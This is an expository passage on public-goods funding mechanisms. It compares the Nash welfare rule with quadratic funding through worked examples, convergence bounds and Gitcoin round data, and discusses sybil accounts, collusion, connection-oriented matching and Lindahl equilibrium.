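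So each round reduces $D$ by at least the current shortfall in $F$. If the pool starts spread evenly over the projects, $D_0$ is at most $|C| \log m$, so the shortfalls sum to at most that amount. The shortfall also never increases between rounds, so after $t$ rounds it is at most $|C| \log m / t$.

The bound depends on the number of projects only through its logarithm, and not at all on the number of people. With 96,000 projects, about the number of eligible bodies sharing the latest *cinque per mille* money, $\log m$ is about 11.5, so roughly 1,150 rounds would guarantee a weighted geometric mean of utilities within 1% of the best possible. Far fewer would probably be enough in practice. In the two-project example, the bound after ten rounds is about 0.14, while the actual shortfall is less than 0.00001.

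### How good an approximate answer is

A distribution that nearly maximises $F$ should also nearly satisfy the rule's fairness guarantees. Suppose $n$ people contribute equally to a pool of 1. Kroer and Peters show that if $F$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its maximum, with $\varepsilon$ below $1/(8n)$, the largest score is at most $1 + 8n\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, compared with 1 at the exact optimum.

If the largest score is $\alpha$, no group could take its own contributions out of the pool and spend them so that every member got more than $\alpha$ times their current utility. With $\alpha = 1$, no group could make all of its members better off by leaving.

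The first of these results is very conservative. To guarantee a largest score of 1.01 among 1,000 people, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about two trillionths, and with ten projects the bound on speed would then require more than a trillion rounds. The organisers of a real scheme could instead compute the scores after each round and stop once the largest is low enough, because the guarantee for groups depends only on the largest score.

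### Ties

The inequality for $D$ answers Greger's second question by proving that the procedure always converges to one distribution, as Greger's simulations suggested. The bound on speed does not prove this by itself because it concerns only $F$, which is the same for all tied distributions. The distributions must repeatedly come arbitrarily close to at least one limit point, and that point is a best distribution because $F$ approaches its maximum. If we take this point as $\delta^*$, then $D$ never increases and gets arbitrarily close to zero, so it converges to zero and the whole sequence converges to $\delta^*$.

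The starting distribution determines which of the tied distributions the procedure approaches. In the earlier example where $2a + 2b$ ties with $2c + 2d$, starting with one unit on each project leaves the money there, because every score is already 1. Starting with 1.5 on each of $a$ and $b$ and 0.5 on each of $c$ and $d$ also changes nothing. So whoever chooses the starting distribution breaks the tie, and an even start is the obvious neutral choice.

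## Quadratic funding and what the Nash welfare rule shares with it

Repeated proportional giving depends on donors following an agreed formula. Quadratic funding instead lets donors follow their own interests. A sponsor adds money to each project's donations according to a published formula, which can make it worthwhile even for selfish donors to support projects that benefit many people.

### The formula

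Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose the mechanism for campaign finance, open-source software, news media and similar causes. If donor $i$ gives $c_i$ to a project, the project receives

$$F = \Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2$$

A lone gift of 4 produces $(\sqrt 4)^2 = 4$, so the sponsor adds nothing. Four gifts of 1 produce $(1+1+1+1)^2 = 16$, so the sponsor adds 12. Multiplying out the square shows where the extra money comes from:

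$$F = \sum_i c_i + 2\sum_{i<j} \sqrt{c_i c_j}$$

The first sum is what the donors gave. The second is the subsidy, which has one term for each pair of donors to the same project.

### Why selfish donors give enough

Let $V_i(F)$ be the value of the project to person $i$ in euros when it receives $F$. Person $i$ chooses $c_i$ to make $V_i(F) - c_i$ as large as possible. Differentiating the formula shows how much funding an extra euro from them produces:

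$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial c_i} = \frac{\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}}{\sqrt{c_i}}$$

If a donor's square root makes up a tenth of the sum of square roots, one more euro from them brings the project ten. They go on giving until ten euros of funding are worth exactly one euro to them, which means that one euro of funding is worth ten cents. In general, each donor stops when

$$V_i'(F) = \frac{\sqrt{c_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}}$$

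The right-hand side is the donor's share of the sum of square roots, and the shares of all donors add up to 1. Adding up the conditions therefore gives

$$\sum_i V_i'(F) = 1$$

The last euro spent on the project brings the donors one euro of benefit in total. With less funding, another euro would add more than a euro of benefit, and with more funding, the last euro would add less than a euro. The main result of Buterin and colleagues is therefore that donors who each think only of themselves fund the project at the level that maximises total benefit minus cost.

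Suppose ten households share a street, and lighting that costs $F$ euros is worth $20\sqrt F$ euros to each of them. One more euro of funding is then worth $10/\sqrt F$ euros to each household and $100/\sqrt F$ euros to the street. The best budget is €10,000, where another euro of funding is worth one euro to the street. If the households give separately, they stop at a total of €100, where another euro is worth one euro to a single household. Under quadratic funding, each household gives €100. The square roots of their contributions add up to 100, so the project receives the square of that sum, €10,000, of which the sponsor pays €9,000.

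### What the result assumes

The proof assumes that every benefit can be valued in money, and it adds those values up across people. A project worth €100 to a rich person therefore counts for more than one worth €50 to a poor person, even if the poor person needs it more. Buterin and colleagues accept this by assuming that society has already distributed basic resources fairly in some other way. They also assume that a project's value to a person does not depend on what other projects receive, and that each extra euro spent on a project is worth less than the one before.

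The subsidy has to come from outside, or donors have to behave as if it did. Suppose the ten households pay for the subsidy through an equal tax and consider this when they give. One more euro from a household still brings the project ten euros, but nine of them are subsidy, and the household pays 90 cents of that in tax. It therefore pays €1.90 for ten euros of lighting and stops giving when a euro of lighting is worth 19 cents to it, so the budget is only about €2,770. Buterin and colleagues estimate that in a large population, where everyone shares the tax and everyone's gifts respond to it, funding stops when another euro is worth about two euros to everyone together. They expect this underfunding to be much smaller for projects that benefit only a few of the taxpayers, and to disappear if a philanthropist pays the subsidy and donors do not care about the philanthropist's wealth.

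Generous donors cause the opposite problem. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) distinguishes a donor's personal benefit from a project from a "prosocial" utility that also includes concern for others, and measures social welfare by personal benefits alone. Suppose each household on the street counts a tenth of every neighbour's benefit as its own. Their gifts then bring the lighting budget to €36,100. The ten households get €38,000 of benefit from it, so the surplus is €1,900, the same as if selfish households had raised €100 without any subsidy. The best budget would give a surplus of €10,000. This is a serious weakness in a scheme meant for charitable giving, where people usually do care about others.

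Donors also need to know roughly what others will give, because the return on their own gift depends on it. Buterin and colleagues assume complete information, although they say their results do not rely heavily on it. Freitas and Maldonado study the mechanism without that assumption in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*.

### Linear money values

The linear utilities used so far for the Nash welfare rule do not have diminishing returns. If we treat them as amounts of money, no positive budget is ever uniquely optimal, so the optimality result is not useful. Suppose a euro spent on a project is always worth $v_i$ euros to person $i$. If these values add up to less than 1, every euro spent produces a net loss and the best budget is zero. If they add up to more than 1, every euro spent produces a net gain, so a larger budget is always better. If they add up to exactly 1, all budgets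 are equally good.

In the two-project example, a euro spent on $a$ is worth a total of 2 to the two people and a euro spent on $b$ is worth 3, so both projects should receive unlimited funding. If we divide all the values by 10, the totals become 0.2 and 0.3, and neither project should receive anything. The Nash welfare rule chooses $1.5a + 0.5b$ in both cases, because it does not depend on the scale of people's values and takes the size of the pool as given.

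Donors' behaviour under quadratic funding is just as extreme. If two people each value a euro of project funding at 0.6 euros, each person's best gift is 2.25 times the other's. Once either gives anything, both keep raising their gifts in response to each other until their budgets run out. If they value it at 0.4 euros, each person's best gift is less than half of the other's, so both gifts shrink to nothing.

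### Two formulas that give different amounts

Quadratic funding and the Nash welfare rule both turn individual contributions into funding for public goods. Greger treats quadratic funding as a related design that uses taxes to cover the difference between what people give and what the projects receive.

As a formula, the Nash welfare rule does not generalise quadratic funding. If there is one project and 100 people give 1 each, the Nash welfare rule pays out 100 and quadratic funding pays out 10,000. The Nash welfare rule never spends more than the pool, so no choice of values can make the two amounts equal.

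The formulas also use different information. Under quadratic funding, a donor decides how much to give to each project, and a project's funding depends only on the gifts to it. Under the Nash welfare rule, a person makes one contribution and reports how much they value each project, and a project's funding can depend on how people value the others. For example, if person 1 in the compromise example came to value their pet project $a$ at 3 instead of 1.5, the shared project $x$ would lose part of its money even though nobody's opinion of $x$ had changed.

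There is a family of formulas that quadratic funding does belong to. Buterin and colleagues consider mechanisms that apply some function $h$ to each gift, add up the results and apply another function $g$ to the total. They look for a formula that counters free-riding by making an extra euro from one donor work as if the other donors had chipped in too. More precisely, someone who provides a tenth of the total, as measured by $h$, should bring the project ten euros by giving one more. This requires

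$$g'\Big(\sum_j h(c_j)\Big)\, h'(c_i) = \frac{\sum_j h(c_j)}{h(c_i)}$$

The condition holds if $g$ is the square and $h$ is the square root. *Spinoza, Leibniz, Kant, and Weyl* (2022) studies which choices of $g$ and $h$ in the same family maximise welfare, so it generalises quadratic funding in a quite different way. Ordinary giving is also in the family, since $g$ and $h$ can both leave their inputs unchanged. The Nash welfare rule is not, because a project's funding under it depends on more than the gifts to that project.

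### The same target

The two mechanisms have the same target if each person $i$ values a distribution $\delta$ at $C_i \log u_i(\delta)$ euros, where $u_i$ is their linear utility and $C_i$ is the amount they would contribute under the Nash welfare rule. The logarithm gives these values diminishing returns, which linear values lack.

Nobody has fixed the size of the pool now. The efficient funding levels are those that maximise total value minus total cost:

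$$\sum_i C_i \log u_i(\delta) - \sum_x \delta(x)$$

Split the choice into a total budget $T$ and the fraction of it that each project receives. Utilities are linear, so $u_i(\delta)$ is $T$ times the utility that person $i$ would get from one unit of money divided in those fractions. Write $\bar\delta$ for that division of one unit. The expression becomes

$$\Big(|C| \log T - T\Big) + \sum_i C_i \log u_i(\bar\delta)$$

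The two parts can be maximised separately. The first is largest when its derivative $|C|/T - 1$ is zero, so the efficient total is $T = |C|$, the sum of the $C_i$. The second is the logarithm of the weighted product that the Nash welfare rule maximises, so the efficient distribution is the Nash distribution. Its total cost equals the pool that people would have contributed, although the problem did not include this as a constraint.

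The result depends on the logarithm. In the two-project example, suppose the money values are $2\sqrt{u_i}$ instead of $\log u_i$. Another unit on $b$ is worth $3/\sqrt{u_2}$ to person 2, so $u_2$ must be 9. The condition for $a$ is then $1/\sqrt{u_1} + 1/3 = 1$, which gives $u_1 = 2.25$. The efficient distribution is $2.25a + 2.25b$. It divides the money evenly between the projects and costs more than twice as much as the Nash distribution.

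So the Nash distribution is a special case of the efficient outcome that quadratic funding aims at, which is nearly the reverse of saying that the Nash welfare rule generalises quadratic funding. It is also doubtful that real contributions measure the monetary value people place on projects in this way. Someone may contribute €30 because that is 0.5% of their income tax or all they can afford.

### The two-project example under quadratic funding

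With these logarithmic values, another euro on project $x$ is worth $C_i u_i(x)/u_i(\delta)$ to person $i$. In the Nash distribution, this number is also the fraction of the project's money that person $i$ pays. Under quadratic funding, it has to equal their share of the sum of square roots. That sum is $\sqrt{\delta(x)}$, so their gift is

$$c_i = \delta(x) \left(\frac{C_i\, u_i(x)}{u_i(\delta)}\right)^2$$

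The gift is therefore the person's payment under the Nash welfare rule multiplied by the fraction of the project's money that this payment provides. Someone who would pay a third of a project's cost under the Nash welfare rule gives only a third of that payment themselves, and the sponsor supplies the rest. The two-project example, where the Nash distribution is $1.5a + 0.5b$, works out as follows:

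| | Payment under the Nash welfare rule | Fraction of the project's money | Gift under quadratic funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 to $a$ | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Person 2 to $a$ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Person 2 to $b$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The formula turns gifts of 2/3 and 1/6 into $(\sqrt{2/3} + \sqrt{1/6})^2 = 1.5$ for $a$. Person 2 is the only donor to $b$, so $b$ receives just the 0.5 they gave. The gifts add up to 4/3 and the projects cost 2, so the sponsor pays 2/3, all of it to $a$. These are the only gifts in this example that neither person can gain by changing.

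### Two equilibria in the compromise example

In the compromise example, quadratic funding can miss its target. Let both people again have money values of $\log u_i$.

If each person gives 1/2 to $x$, the project receives $(2\sqrt{1/2})^2 = 2$ and the sponsor pays 1. Each person has a utility of 2, so another euro on their pet project would be worth only $1.5/2 = 0.75$ to them. As its only donor, they would get no subsidy, so they don't give to it. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it puts everything on $x$, as the Nash welfare rule does.

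In a second equilibrium, person 1 gives 1 to $a$ and person 2 gives 1 to $b$. Each has a utility of 1.5, so another euro on $x$ would be worth $1/1.5$, or about 67 cents, to each of them. Together that is €1.33, so $x$ is worth funding. But the first person to give to $x$ would get no subsidy and pay a full euro for 67 cents of benefit, so neither gives to $x$. Total spending is 2 in both equilibria, but the second is worse for both people.

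Under quadratic funding, a project that is worth funding can fail to attract its first donor, because that donor compares the cost with their own benefit alone, as they would without any subsidy. Buterin and colleagues say that donors begin to give exactly when a project is worth funding, but this is wrong for a project that has no donors yet. The problem can arise even when there is only one project, so it does not depend on projects being substitutes. If that project's first euro is worth 90 cents to each of two people, neither will give first, although together they value it at €1.80.

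Once a project has one donor, the first cent from each other person attracts a very large subsidy relative to its size, so everybody who values the project gives something. The proof then applies to that project. With logarithmic values, every equilibrium of quadratic funding is therefore the Nash distribution for the projects that received any gifts, and costs $|C|$ in total. The Nash distribution for the full list of projects is always one of these equilibria. The others leave out a project that should have received money. Repeated proportional giving has a similar weakness, since a project that starts with no money never gets any.

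A small gift to $x$ is enough to upset the bad equilibrium in the compromise example. Suppose person 2 gives 0.01 to $x$ and person 1 responds before person 2 can take it back. Person 1's best gift to $x$ is now 0.04. Person 2's best reply is 0.16, and person 1's is then 0.64. By then $x$ provides nearly all of person 1's utility, and after further replies the gifts to $x$ settle at 0.5 each, with nothing for the pet projects. Under ordinary giving, the two would immediately go back to funding $a$ and $b$. An organiser of quadratic funding could therefore do a lot of good by making sure that every promising project has at least one early donor. The Nash welfare rule does not need early donors, because it is applied to whole distributions and selects the better one directly.

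### Square roots, logarithms and a fixed pool

A second link between the mechanisms appears when we treat each gift as a report of how much the donor values the project. In the street-lighting example, each household gave €100 and valued the project at $20\sqrt F$, or $2\sqrt{100F}$. More generally, if we take every gift $c_i$ to mean that the project is worth $2\sqrt{c_i F}$ to its giver, the budget that maximises total value minus cost is $(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i})^2$, the quadratic-funding formula. If we instead take the gift to mean that the project is worth $c_i \log F$, the best budget is $\sum_i c_i$, the sum of the gifts.

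The same contrast appears when a sponsor has a fixed pool to divide, as most sponsors do. Let $c_i^x$ be person $i$'s gift to project $x$, and $F^x$ the amount the project receives. Dividing the pool in proportion to the quadratic-funding amounts maximises

$$\sum_x \sum_i \sqrt{c_i^x F^x}$$

To see this, write $R^x$ for the sum of the square roots of the gifts to project $x$, so that the expression becomes $\sum_x R^x \sqrt{F^x}$. At the maximum, another euro must add the same amount wherever it goes, so $R^x/\sqrt{F^x}$ is the same for all projects and $F^x$ is proportional to $(R^x)^2$. If we replace each term $\sqrt{c_i^x F^x}$ with $c_i^x \log F^x$, the same argument makes $F^x$ proportional to the plain sum of the gifts. If the pool also equals the total given, each project receives exactly what people gave it.

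The logarithmic version is a case of the Nash welfare rule with a different kind of utility, the Cobb-Douglas utilities that Greger considers. A person's Cobb-Douglas utility is the product of the amounts spent on their projects, each raised to the power of the person's value for that project. Its logarithm is the sum, over projects, of the person's value times the logarithm of the funding. The Nash welfare rule therefore funds each project in proportion to people's values for it, weighted by their contributions.

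In Greger's example, two people contribute 6 each. Person 1 values $a$ and $b$ equally, person 2 values $b$ and $c$ equally, and each person's utility is the product of the amounts on their two projects. If each splits their contribution evenly, the gifts are 3 to $a$, 6 to $b$ and 3 to $c$. The table compares three ways of dividing the 12 units:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Utility of each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
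| Equilibrium when people give separately | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Nash welfare rule (even gifts as made) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Quadratic-funding proportions for the even gifts | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

People who give separately put too little into the project they share. Dividing the pool in quadratic-funding proportions, calculated from the even gifts, puts too much into it by the standard of these utilities and leaves neither person better off than separate giving does. Real donors would adjust their gifts if they knew the sponsor would divide the pool this way, so the last row does not predict how a quadratic-funding round would end.

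A limited pool also weakens the optimality result. Buterin and colleagues suggest paying each project a fraction $\alpha$ of the quadratic-funding amount plus a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the plain sum of its gifts, with $\alpha$ low enough to fit the budget. If a project has $N$ donors who value it equally, one more euro from any of them raises its funding by $1 + \alpha(N - 1)$ euros. They stop giving when the last euro of funding is worth $N/(1 + \alpha(N-1))$ euros to all of them together. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that last euro is worth €1.82 for a project with two donors and €9.17 for a project with 100. Moving a euro from the first project to the second would create a large gain, but no donor has a reason to do it.

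*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) compares the quadratic division of a limited pool with that of a planner who makes another euro have the same total value in every project. It finds that the two divisions differ more when the pool is small relative to what the full formula would pay, when donations are concentrated in some projects and evenly spread in others, and when there are more contributors. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) is more favourable. In its model, people have a reason to give to a project when another euro there is worth more than the average across projects, so their gifts tend to bring the projects' marginal values closer together. But shifting the pool costs donors more as contributions grow, which limits how much they will shift. *Mechanisms to Fund Open Source* is more critical than either, arguing that the versions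 of quadratic funding in use are inefficient and often do worse than more common ways of allocating money.

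## Where the two mechanisms part: subsidy, head counts and identities

Unlike the Nash welfare rule, quadratic funding needs a sponsor, whose bill grows quickly with the number of donors. If $n$ people each give $c$ to a project, the formula awards it $n^2c$, and the sponsor pays $(n-1)/n$ of that. The sponsor's share is 90% with ten equal donors and 99% with 100. In *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, Freitas concludes that quadratic funding helps a funder who already has money learn what people want, but is not a way to raise money.

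The subsidy also depends on how similarly donors divide their money. Suppose ten people give 10 each. If each backs a different project, the sponsor owes nothing. If they all back the same project, or each give 1 to each of the same ten projects, the sponsor owes 900. Ricardo Pasquini proves in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* that the subsidy is largest when all donors divide their money in the same proportions. A platform that makes it easy to copy other people's choices therefore increases the subsidy its sponsors owe.

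### Gitcoin's matching pools

Gitcoin is a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, mostly connected with the Ethereum blockchain. In the rounds Pasquini studied, sponsors funded a fixed matching pool for each category of projects, and donors then had two to three weeks to give. When the subsidies set by the formula added up to more than a category's pool, Gitcoin cut them all by the same factor.

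Pasquini analysed the individual gifts in two rounds from late 2020. Amounts are in DAI, a cryptocurrency designed to be worth one US dollar.

| | September–October 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 1,234 | 4,953 |
| Projects | 249 | 444 |
| Pool for each main category | 120,000, later 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Full subsidy ÷ pool at the end: applications | about 20 | about 50 |
| Full subsidy ÷ pool at the end: infrastructure | about 20 | about 50 |
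| Full subsidy ÷ pool at the end: community | about 12 | about 120 |

In the main categories, the full subsidy exceeded the pool in less than four days, and in a few cases on the second day. By the end of the December round, the full subsidy for community projects was about 12 million DAI, but the pool held only 100,000. A community project with 100 gifts of 1 DAI each would have received a subsidy of about 83 DAI instead of 9,900. Projects in some small categories received a much larger share of the full subsidy, and one category did not use up its pool.

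In theory, donors give less when the sponsor matches less. Pasquini found that gifts shrank in three of the first round's four categories as the ratio of full subsidy to pool rose. But that ratio climbs throughout a round, so the pattern could just mean that late donors give less. An unplanned change on 23 September 2020 allows a better test, because new sponsors raised the three main pools by 25% while a smaller fourth category kept its old pool. Gifts in the main categories showed no clear rise relative to the fourth. This is not very surprising, since a 25% larger pool lowers a ratio of 15 only to 12, and new gifts soon pushed the ratio up again.

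Sponsors still supplied most of the money in later rounds. Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* lists $600,000 of matching funds for a 2025 round, compared with $95,278 in gifts from 9,991 donors. In October 2025, Gitcoin had $300,000 of matching funds for two rounds, and about 1,286 donors gave $36,657. Under the Nash welfare rule alone, the October donors would have had only their $36,657 to divide.

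A sponsor could also add money to a pool that the Nash welfare rule divides. If people's contributions were still the exponents, an extra $300,000 would have multiplied every project's amount by about 9.2 and left the proportions unchanged. The sponsor would decide in advance how much to give, and new donors would not create a shortfall.

### Counting people and counting money

Once the pool is fixed, quadratic funding becomes a rule for dividing money, but its division differs from that of the Nash welfare rule. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* gives the simplest version to compare, in which the sponsor splits only the matching pool in quadratic-funding proportions and can keep the donors' gifts for a later round.

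If 60 people give 1 each to $a$ and 40 give 1 each to $b$, the formula amounts are $60^2 = 3{,}600$ and $40^2 = 1{,}600$, so $a$ gets about 69% of the pool and $b$ about 31%. The Nash welfare rule gives 60% and 40%, provided each person values only the project they back. The table adds two more lopsided cases:

| Gifts to $a$ | Gifts to $b$ | Quadratic-funding proportions | Nash welfare rule |
|---|---|---|---|
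| 60 people give 1 each | 40 people give 1 each | 69 : 31 | 60 : 40 |
| 90 people give 1 each | 10 people give 1 each | 99 : 1 | 90 : 10 |
| 1 person gives 100 | 100 people give 1 each | 1 : 99 | 50 : 50 |

When all gifts to a project are equal, its formula amount is the total given times the number of donors. This protects small donors against a rich one, as in the last row, but it also favors majorities over minorities. In the second row, a tenth of the donors direct only about 1% of the pool.

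The result also depends on how supporters divide among similar projects. If the 60 supporters of $a$ split evenly between two versions of it, each version has a formula amount of 900, and together they get 53% of the pool instead of 69%. Under the Nash welfare rule, the two versions would still get 60% together.

One argument for counting people is free-riding. Each donor ignores the benefit to everyone else, so gifts understate the value of a popular project by more than they would for a project with a single rich backer. Another argument is inequality. *A Mild Critique of Quadratic Funding* asks whether someone who earns $100 a day gets ten times as much satisfaction as someone who earns $10, and answers "probably not". This criticism of quadratic funding applies more strongly to the Nash welfare rule, which gives a person who contributes 100 times as much as another 100 times the weight,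 whereas the square root used in quadratic funding is only ten times as large.

The argument for counting money is that the contributors paid for the pool. Suppose the people in the last row of the table divided their own 200 in quadratic-funding proportions. Project $a$ would get about 2, although its supporter had paid in 100. That person would do far better to leave and fund $a$ alone. Gitcoin's donors don't have this reason to leave, because each project keeps the gifts made to it and the formula divides only the sponsors' money. Counting people is therefore easier to defend when the money comes from a sponsor.

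Even with a sponsor's money, a large following is good evidence of a large benefit only if donors know what they are funding. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* reports interviews with eight volunteers who managed Gitcoin rounds. Six of them complained that quadratic funding rewarded the most popular projects too heavily, and some thought that marketing and name recognition mattered more than quality. One of the six added that projects that promote themselves loudly lose support after a round or two if they don't deliver. Many rounds cap how much one project can take from the pool. In the larger of the October 2025 rounds, ten of the 55 projects reached the cap of $10,000.

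### Fake accounts and traded gifts

A mechanism that counts contributors needs a way to verify that each account belongs to a different person. Under full quadratic funding, a gift of 100 brings a project 100 if it comes from one account, but 10,000 if the giver splits it evenly over 100 accounts. A limited subsidy pool reduces the gain from splitting but doesn't remove it. If the sponsor can pay only a twentieth of the full subsidy, the 100 accounts still bring the project $100 + 9{,}900/20 = 595$. Under the Nash welfare rule, splitting a gift over several accounts doesn't change what any project receives.

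Real people can get a similar effect by trading gifts. Suppose two project owners have 100 each. If each funds only their own project, each project gets 100. If each gives 50 to both projects, each project gets 200, half of it from the sponsor. Either owner can cheat by accepting the other's 50 and putting their whole 100 into their own project, which then gets 291 while the other gets 50. In a single round, the incentive to cheat undermines the deal. But Gitcoin held rounds every few months, and Pasquini shows that owners can then sustain the deal by threatening to stop cooperating if the other cheats.

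Larger groups can tolerate some cheating. If 25 owners agree to spread their money over one another's projects, an owner who keeps to the deal gains when more than 20% of the group do the same. That threshold rises to about 60% when the sponsor pays only a twentieth of the full subsidy.

In the 2020 data, about one in five gifts from a project's team to another project drew a gift in return. People who work in the same field often like each other's projects, so this may not be collusion. Pasquini's theory predicts more trading between categories than within them, because projects in different categories do not compete for the same pool. Only the community projects fit this prediction, as 71% of their reciprocal gifts crossed categories when chance would produce 67%. The figure for applications was 56%, well below chance. The evidence for deliberate trading is therefore weak, although Gitcoin's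 lists of team members may have missed some links between donors and projects.

The Nash welfare rule offers no subsidy for people to capture by trading gifts, though they may still gain by misreporting what they value.

### Paying less for agreement among similar donors

*Fair Decisions through Plurality* proposes a variant called connection-oriented quadratic funding. Ordinary quadratic funding adds a subsidy for every pair of donors to a project, while the variant adds one for every pair of groups:

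$$\text{subsidy} = \sum_{g,h} \sqrt{\Big(\sum_{i \in g \setminus h} c_i\, w_{i,g}\Big)\Big(\sum_{j \in h \setminus g} c_j\, w_{j,h}\Big)}$$

Here $c_i$ is person $i$'s gift to the project, and $w_{i,g}$ measures how strongly that person belongs to group $g$. Each person's weights add up to 1. The first bracket counts only members of $g$ who are not in $h$, and the second counts only members of $h$ who are not in $g$. If either bracket is empty, the pair adds nothing.

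Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it used the projects as groups. Everyone who gives to a project belongs to its group, weighted by the share of their giving that goes to that project. As a result, someone who gives only to project $x$ adds nothing to its subsidy. All donors to $x$ belong to the group for $x$, so any pair that includes this group has an empty bracket.

Two people who each give 1 to $x$ and 1 to $y$ also bring $x$ no subsidy, because they belong to the same groups. If the second person gives to $z$ instead of $y$, the subsidy for $x$ is 1, compared with 2 under ordinary quadratic funding. (A fixed pool would then scale these amounts.)

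The owner of the 100 fake accounts that all give to one project now gains nothing from them. To benefit, the owner would have to send a substantial part of the money to a variety of other projects. Genuine supporters who give to only one project also have less influence. In *GIV-a-Palooza Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024), the crowdfunding platform Giveth explained to one project that its donors had little effect on the matching because most of them had given to no other project.

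Giveth also ran the October 2025 rounds for Gitcoin, with identity checks and a minimum gift of one dollar for matching. Giveth reports that removing the remaining suspected fake accounts by hand made no practical difference to the results under the variant. The formula may have neutralised those accounts, or the identity checks may have left too few to matter.

All eight round managers thought the variant distributed money better than ordinary quadratic funding. But one objected that it penalises people who independently reach the same conclusion about which projects deliver results, and four worried that it gave people less reason to take part.

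The paper also simulates 25 donors, in five groups of five, who care about one another to varying degrees. Over 50 trials for each setting, the variant did at least as well as ordinary quadratic funding by total benefit minus cost, even when donors' concern for one another did not follow group lines. Ordinary quadratic funding overspends when donors care about one another, so this comparison favors a formula that pays less. The simulations had one project, an unlimited pool and groups set in advance. On Gitcoin, projects compete for a fixed pool, and donors can change their groups by changing their gifts.

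The variant spread quickly. Between late 2023 and the study, Gitcoin hosted 38 rounds that distributed about $4.5 million. Organisers chose the variant, or a blend of it with ordinary quadratic funding, in 32 of these rounds, which distributed about $4 million. The paper reports 89% adoption, which matches the share of the money; the share of rounds was 84%. One of the paper's three authors worked part-time at Gitcoin during part of the project.

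### What donors have to report

Quadratic funding takes a separate gift for each project, so donors can ignore projects that do not interest them, and organisers can add a project without asking anyone to revise their answers. Deciding how much to give is the hard part. Freitas imagines 1,000 donors, 999 of whom give $1 each. If the last donor gives $2 instead of $1, the project's funding rises by more than $800.

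Freitas and Maldonado prove that when people do not know one another's preferences, quadratic funding is efficient only in special cases. One is the street-lighting example, where the benefit grows with the square root of the funding and each household's best gift is €100 whatever its neighbours give. With most other kinds of benefit, donors have to guess what others will give, and the project ends up with too much or too little money.

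Under the Nash welfare rule, people can list their values honestly without predicting anyone else's contribution, and the list can include preferences that their gifts would not show. Suppose 60 people approve only of $a$, while 40 approve of both $a$ and $b$. The Nash welfare rule puts everything into $a$, which all 100 people approve of. Under quadratic funding, if those 40 happen to give to $b$, then $b$ receives 31% of a fixed pool, and the other 60 people don't benefit from that money.

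But assigning values to projects can be a lot of work. The first of the 2020 rounds had 249 projects, and the typical donor gave to only three. People would probably rate just a few projects under the Nash welfare rule too. If the organiser treats blanks as zeros, the rule could miss a compromise that many people would have liked.

### Use in practice

Quadratic funding has spread beyond Gitcoin and Giveth. According to the Tor Project's *Pool Splits across all 10 projects*, an internet-freedom campaign will use the formula to divide its matching pool among ten projects. But Manifold, a prediction-market site, tried the mechanism for charitable donations in 2022 and dropped it. A member of its team explains in a comment on Freitas's essay that they did so because it didn't seem very useful for encouraging people to give more, or particularly good at choosing between charities.

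Gitcoin has been relying less on the formula. It used six funding mechanisms in its October 2025 programme and concluded that quadratic funding alone was "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure. MathildaDV (2026) announced in *Gitcoin DAO* that the whole grants programme would close in the second quarter of 2026 and that monthly campaigns on narrower topics would replace it. The draft plan, Mathilda DV.eth's *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (2026), proposes paying for these with investment returns and partners' money instead of drawing down the matching pool. It also calls for a tighter focus and better reporting of results, so the cost of matching was only one of several reasons for the change.

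Freitas thinks quadratic funding is especially unsuitable for helping donors coordinate, because nearly all the money it distributes comes from the sponsor. The Nash welfare rule is designed for that task, but it is unclear whether any organisation uses it to divide real contributions. Kroer and Peters's tests on participatory budgeting ballots showed that a computer can handle the calculation for a city, but they are little evidence of how people would behave with their own money at stake.

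Lightcone Commons, a philanthropy platform that has completed its first round of grants, works on a similar problem. It helps funders split the cost of projects that several of them want to support. Its funders commit nothing in advance, whereas the Nash welfare rule needs contributions that people have already paid in or promised to spend as the rule directs.

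## Personal prices, Lindahl equilibrium and the core

People who have paid into a pool may wonder whether they are paying a fair price for what they get, and whether some of them would do better to take their money out and spend it together elsewhere. Economists study the first question using Lindahl equilibrium and the second using the core. With linear utility and no limit on what a project can absorb, the Nash welfare rule's outcome is a Lindahl equilibrium and lies in the core, although the core requirement is weaker than it sounds.

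### The same projects at different prices

In an ordinary market, people face the same price for bread and buy different amounts. But a public good such as street lighting is the same for everyone on the street, so only the price can differ from person to person. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed personalised taxes along these lines in 1919. Foley (1970), in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods*, formalised the idea as an equilibrium and proved that one exists under standard assumptions.

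In the funding model, let $p_i(x)$ be the price that person $i$ pays for each unit of money spent on project $x$. A distribution $\delta$ and a set of personal prices form a Lindahl equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

- At their own prices, each person can afford $\delta$ with their contribution $C_i$, and nothing else they could afford would give them a higher utility.
- For each project that receives money, everyone's prices add up to 1. For each project that receives none, they add up to at most 1.

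Under the condition on sums, people jointly cover the cost of what they fund, since a unit of spending costs one unit of money. Kroer and Peters also explain the condition with an imaginary producer who sells the projects. If the prices for a project added up to more than 1, the producer could make unlimited profits by supplying more of it. If they added up to less than 1 for a funded project, the producer would lose money and stop supplying it.

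### Prices for the Nash distribution

Take the distribution $\delta$ that the Nash welfare rule chooses, and set

$$p_i(x) = C_i\, \frac{u_i(x)}{u_i(\delta)}$$

Everyone's prices for project $x$ then add up to its score. At the Nash distribution, funded projects have a score of 1 and unfunded ones have a score of at most 1, so the condition on sums holds. To check what people can afford, let $y$ be any other list of amounts for the projects. At these prices it costs person $i$

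$$\sum_x p_i(x)\, y(x) = C_i\, \frac{u_i(y)}{u_i(\delta)}$$

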